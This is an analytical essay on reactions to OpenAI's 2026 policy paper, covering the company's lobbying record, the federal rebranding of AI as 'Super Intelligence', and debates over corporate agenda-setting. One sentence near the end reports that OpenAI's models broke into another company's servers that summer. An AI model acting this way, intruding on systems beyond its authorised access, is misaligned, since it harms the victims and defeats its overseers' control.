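Salvaggio calls the April paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy in the form of policy proposals. His best example is the section on helping workers start AI-assisted businesses, which he describes as "a product pitch, not a policy" because it gives the government no clear role. This criticism goes a little too far, since the proposal includes financing, which a government could provide. He is more convincing when he points out that OpenAI asks governments to create ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. The company could already do this for its own models. Salvaggio also writes that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to its former superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. In his view, OpenAI now wants the public to pay for research that the company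 neglected.

*The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (Nemitz, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper with what the company has lobbied for. Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, reads the paper as "corporate reputation management" and notes how little of it would be compulsory. For example, OpenAI would encourage employers to try a four-day week, whereas German car workers have a 35-hour week because their unions negotiated binding agreements. He also finds no mention of competition law or data privacy, two areas where new rules could cost OpenAI a great deal.

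Goldman quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism." Leicht argues that changes as large as a new tax system need years of political work. A company that proposes them without doing that work can look constructive while it opposes smaller rules that might pass. This criticism would hold even if all 20 ideas were good. Leicht would prefer the AI industry to spend its political money on getting the ideas adopted.

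Nathan Calvin was more hopeful, despite his past disputes with OpenAI. He is general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, and he had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken a California bill. OpenAI had implied that Elon Musk was secretly funding Encode. Calvin told Goldman that the paper was "a real improvement" on earlier ones, and he liked its suggestions on audits, incident reports and limits on government use of AI. He hoped OpenAI would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies" it had endorsed. His praise carries more weight because he is an opponent of the company, and his hope can be checked against what OpenAI and its executives do next.

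### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects to the whole subject, not only to one company's paper. O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate power into puzzles about a future machine. While governments set up teams to study extreme risks, software already sets the pace of work in Amazon warehouses, and poorly paid moderators look at violent and abusive material to train AI filters. In O'Sullivan's view, the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it, and the warnings make them seem indispensable.

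He also argues that forecasts so often put human-level AI five to twenty years away because that is soon enough to justify huge investments but late enough that nobody has to answer for the results yet. Once people accept that the technology is inevitable, he writes, "we stop asking whether it should be built". This is the power that Bachrach and Baratz described, because the most important option, not building it, never comes up for a decision.

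Some of his evidence is weak. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a sign that governments care most about future systems, but Trump had revoked that order in January 2025. Forecasts have also changed, and the AI Futures Project now expects automated AI researchers in 2027, which leaves very little time to postpone accountability. And concern about the future does not always displace concern about the present. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from AI.

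O'Sullivan's argument works better against particular uses of the word. For example, if a company answers a question about warehouse monitoring with a plan for the age of superintelligence, it has changed the subject. His remedies include requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. People who fear superintelligence want both, so the two camps have more in common than his essay suggests.

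### The new official name

Trump's September order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's term for all AI. Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo that the name matters because the word is part of a debate about how AI will turn out. Investors such as Marc Andreessen expect more powerful AI to bring faster science and greater prosperity. For Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superintelligence means a machine that could kill everyone. Trump entered that debate by adopting the word as a compliment.

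In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, Litt (2026) complains that the usual vocabulary already puts too much weight on intelligence and too little "on artifice". The new name drops "artificial", the only word in the old one that reminded people that somebody makes these systems.

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, connects the name "Super Intelligence" to Trump's wish to dominate. When Trump promoted a new government website, he said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Some of the industry followed him, including Musk, who said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who used the term on a call with investors.

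The name makes a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss, which may matter more than its tone. In early December Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pass such a ban, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Under the federal definition, the ban would cover spam filters, so anyone who wants to write it into law now has to redefine the word and explain why the government's meaning is wrong. There is no sign that Trump intended this. His stated reasons for the name are that he dislikes the word "artificial" and believes "super" is more accurate.

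Other officials have limited the name's use. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model close to "the high bar of super intelligence", a use nearer the word's usual meaning. Even federal agencies mix the terms. Giella found that half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" had "AI" in their names.

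### Does the April paper cost OpenAI anything?

OpenAI's main financial commitment in April, its grant programme, is weak evidence of the company's sincerity, because a company that cared only about its image could easily afford it. Twenty grants at the full $100,000 would cost $2 million, plus some free use of OpenAI's own models. By comparison, POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $2.5 million each.

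Without any new law, OpenAI could have published its own incident reports on a fixed schedule or promised a share of its revenue to the public fund it proposed. The reported offer of a 5 percent stake would cost OpenAI's shareholders something, but the April paper did not include it.

On corporate governance, OpenAI advises other companies to copy a structure it already has. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that all but two of the 11 directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI also sit on the company's board. The second of those two, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. The board changed because of that agreement, not because of the April paper's advice.

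The June proposals for compulsory tests and independent audits would cost OpenAI money and could embarrass it, but only if Congress passes them. Dario Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic more, because it would let the government block one of the company's own models. Both companies can still gain if the rules burden their rivals as well, so their willingness to accept these burdens is a useful sign of sincerity but not proof.

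### Does the paper match OpenAI's lobbying?

California's 2024 Senate Bill 1047 is the best test because it contained several ideas that OpenAI later proposed. The table builds on comparisons by Salvaggio and Nemitz.

| Subject | SB 1047 | OpenAI's 20 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory | Standards first, then audits for a narrow set of models |
| Incident reports | Compulsory | A reporting system, with no word on whether companies must use it |
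| Public access | CalCompute, a public cloud for researchers and start-ups | Affordable AI for everyone |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | Not on the list |
| Catastrophic harm | Developers could be liable | Not on the list |

The bill and OpenAI's list overlap most on goals. OpenAI's list leaves out the parts of the bill that would have let other people hold a developer to account, through the courts or through its own employees.

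OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, dated 21 August 2024. The company supported "the intent behind some of its provisions" but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon named the bill's safety protocols and its new oversight board, he objected to the state running them, not to what developers would have to do.

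The letter does not fully support Salvaggio's claim that OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto the bill, which Newsom vetoed that September. Kwon sent the governor a copy and mentioned that members of Congress had urged a veto, but he did not ask for one himself. OpenAI may have asked in private.

If OpenAI had objected only to a state making the rules, it should have pushed for equally strict federal ones. The letter endorsed three bills in Congress, which would give the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis, provide researchers with computing resources and support AI education. None would have required developers to accept audits. Then in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. So for at least those seven months, OpenAI wanted rules that were weaker as well as federal.

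OpenAI's position has since become stricter. The June 2026 blueprint included compulsory testing, and *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a state law it once fought. Stan thinks this is because OpenAI cares most about "who holds the pen". That is plausible, but every lobby wants to help write the rules. The rules OpenAI asks for have also become harder on OpenAI, which is more revealing. The company may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, or it may have seen regulation coming and wanted to shape it. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that it was hiring more policy staff in September as both parties pushed for new laws, which fits either explanation.

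Its executives' political donations are harder to reconcile with the June blueprint. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the AI industry. Goldman reports that Lehane is considered a force behind it. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, but OpenAI now wants Congress to adopt the law's main requirements nationwide. Brockman's donations were his own, not the company's, but a politician considering sponsoring a safety bill may not care about the difference.

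### The European code of practice

Nemitz's European evidence is less conclusive. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how companies can comply. Nemitz cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had helped weaken the code's provisions on copyright and discrimination. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and written by independent experts who consulted many interested groups. Both accounts can be true, because independent experts can give way to companies that comment on their drafts.

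The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI said the next day that it intended to sign, making it the second leading AI company to do so after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The signature doesn't settle the question, since a company would be happy to sign a code it had weakened. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI used the occasion to ask for simpler rules and launch a campaign for more AI infrastructure, some of which it hoped to help build. Showing what OpenAI changed in the code would require comparing its comments with each draft.

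Two of Nemitz's other points are weaker than he thinks. Sam Altman suggested in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU over the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Microsoft and a trade group lobbied to keep data on individual data centres secret. Microsoft is OpenAI's close partner, but its lobbying is not evidence of OpenAI's views.

### Is OpenAI's product the answer?

"Policymercial" describes part of the paper well, but not all of it. By a rough count, four of its 20 ideas would directly increase demand for AI or make it cheaper to supply: help for AI-assisted businesses, the "Right to AI", faster grid expansion and AI-equipped laboratories. A wealth fund that bought shares in AI companies could be a fifth. Most of the others, such as portable benefits and wage insurance, would not generate sales for OpenAI, and higher taxes on profits would cost it money.

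OpenAI's paper treats the arrival of superintelligence as settled and asks how society should adapt. Officials who start from its list can choose between tax credits and training grants, but they will not find a proposal to build AI more slowly, break up large AI companies or make developers pay for the damage their models do. Advocates of slowing down would call the first of these the most important omission.

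OpenAI had started from a similar premise in its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan, telling the White House that it believed the social and economic value of steadily increasing intelligence was "super-exponential". If each step in ability is worth far more than the last, almost any investment in the next one looks justified. The claim may be true, but a company raising money for larger models would also want the government to believe it.

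The "speed limits" that Lehane promised in November 2026 fill part of the gap. He made the promise after OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers that summer, which suggests that events can put an option on the agenda even when a company has left it off.

### Did the paper change what officials discussed?

Several of the paper's subjects became prominent in Washington within months of its publication. Most of them predate the paper, so this does not show that OpenAI made them prominent.

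| After the April paper | What had already happened |
|---|---|
| Trump says the government may take stakes in AI companies, June 2026 | He ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025 and bought into Intel that August |
| Sanders proposes a levy paid in shares, June 2026 | Altman proposed one in a 2021 essay |
| Press reports say OpenAI has discussed giving the government a stake, July 2026 | By one account, the talks had begun more than a year earlier |
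| Trump orders voluntary early access to frontier models, June 2026 | The July 2025 Action Plan recommended testing them for security risks |
| Trump adopts "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | He complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, as Hendrix recounts |

Other events could explain the timing equally well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed computer security professionals, and an election was coming in which voters cared about jobs and electricity bills. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, told Goldman that senators had heard much of the paper's content at nine AI forums in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI itself had called for governance of superintelligence in May 2023.

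The more than 400 responses to the paper show interest, but not that any official changed course. Better evidence would be a bill that used OpenAI's wording, or an official who cited the paper as a reason for acting. Kingdon warned that the search for an idea's origin rarely ends, because someone has always suggested it before. On his account, a paper like this one matters mainly because it makes an idea familiar to officials before they get a chance to act on it. OpenAI may have done that for public ownership of AI companies. Support from a leading AI company made the idea harder to dismiss as hostile to business, but nobody can measure how much difference that made.

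### What OpenAI's defenders can say

A company can be right about a policy even when it has an interest in the outcome. Portable benefits, for example, would help people who change jobs, whatever OpenAI hopes to gain by proposing them. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that OpenAI is "the most interested party" in the debate but is correct that governments have fallen behind. She thinks the paper should be taken seriously "as an agenda-setting exercise", as long as OpenAI does not also get to end the conversation. Noema also considers suspicion of technology companies reasonable, but cites Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as proof that a company can take a principled position.

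A company can also support a bill's aims but oppose the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also disliked SB 1047. She told Wiener in a letter that she rarely commented on state bills but felt "an obligation" to comment on this one (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to the state's role or to the details. This defence works for 2024, but it is much harder to apply to March 2025, when OpenAI wanted state laws gone and offered no binding federal rules in their place.

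A company that expects its products to put many people out of work ought to warn governments and suggest what they could do. The most persuasive defense of OpenAI's paper is that the company would have faced worse criticism for saying nothing. But OpenAI could have made the paper less vague by attaching a tax rate or a pledge of its own money to the same ideas, and it could have asked its executives to stop funding campaigns against people who proposed similar ones.

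Some criticism is also impossible to disprove, because it counts against OpenAI whether the company opposes regulation or supports it. Nemitz treats OpenAI's opposition to safety rules as evasion and suspects that it supports audits to keep out smaller competitors. It would be fairer to ask who would pay for the audits, and whether start-ups would have to start paying just as they became rivals.

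### The same questions for everyone else

The Foundation for American Innovation is open to much the same criticism as OpenAI. Hammond announced its new "Super Intelligence Policy" programme by writing that the subject requires "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations" from policymakers and from organisations like his own. A think tank that works on superintelligence gains when people believe this, just as OpenAI gains when people believe they need more AI. The renaming required little of the think tank. It came a month after Trump's order, so the government seems to have influenced the think tank's choice of word, not the reverse. Hammond did show some independence by advising the administration to keep the term for frontier systems instead of applying it to "any old algorithm", as the order does.

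The government has far more power over the agenda than any company, because it can tell its staff which words to use. After Trump's speech to the United Nations, a State Department official told American diplomats to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in their documents and positions. The order committed no money, but it defined the subject in a way that suits an administration trying to win the AI race. Yet Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

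Critics also have interests that can lead them to exaggerate, though these are tiny next to those of a company worth $852 billion. Nemitz published a book about AI and dictatorship in the same month as his article, and campaign groups find it easier to raise money when people are alarmed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, and Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block the company's releases.

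Encode does well on the question about lobbying. Calvin praised audits and incident reports when OpenAI proposed them, and Encode's co-director, Adam Billen, has urged Representative Lori Trahan to oppose legislation that would override state AI safeguards. The group's position loses it possible allies in the industry and in Congress, where a law that combined national safety rules with limits on the states might have a better chance of passing.
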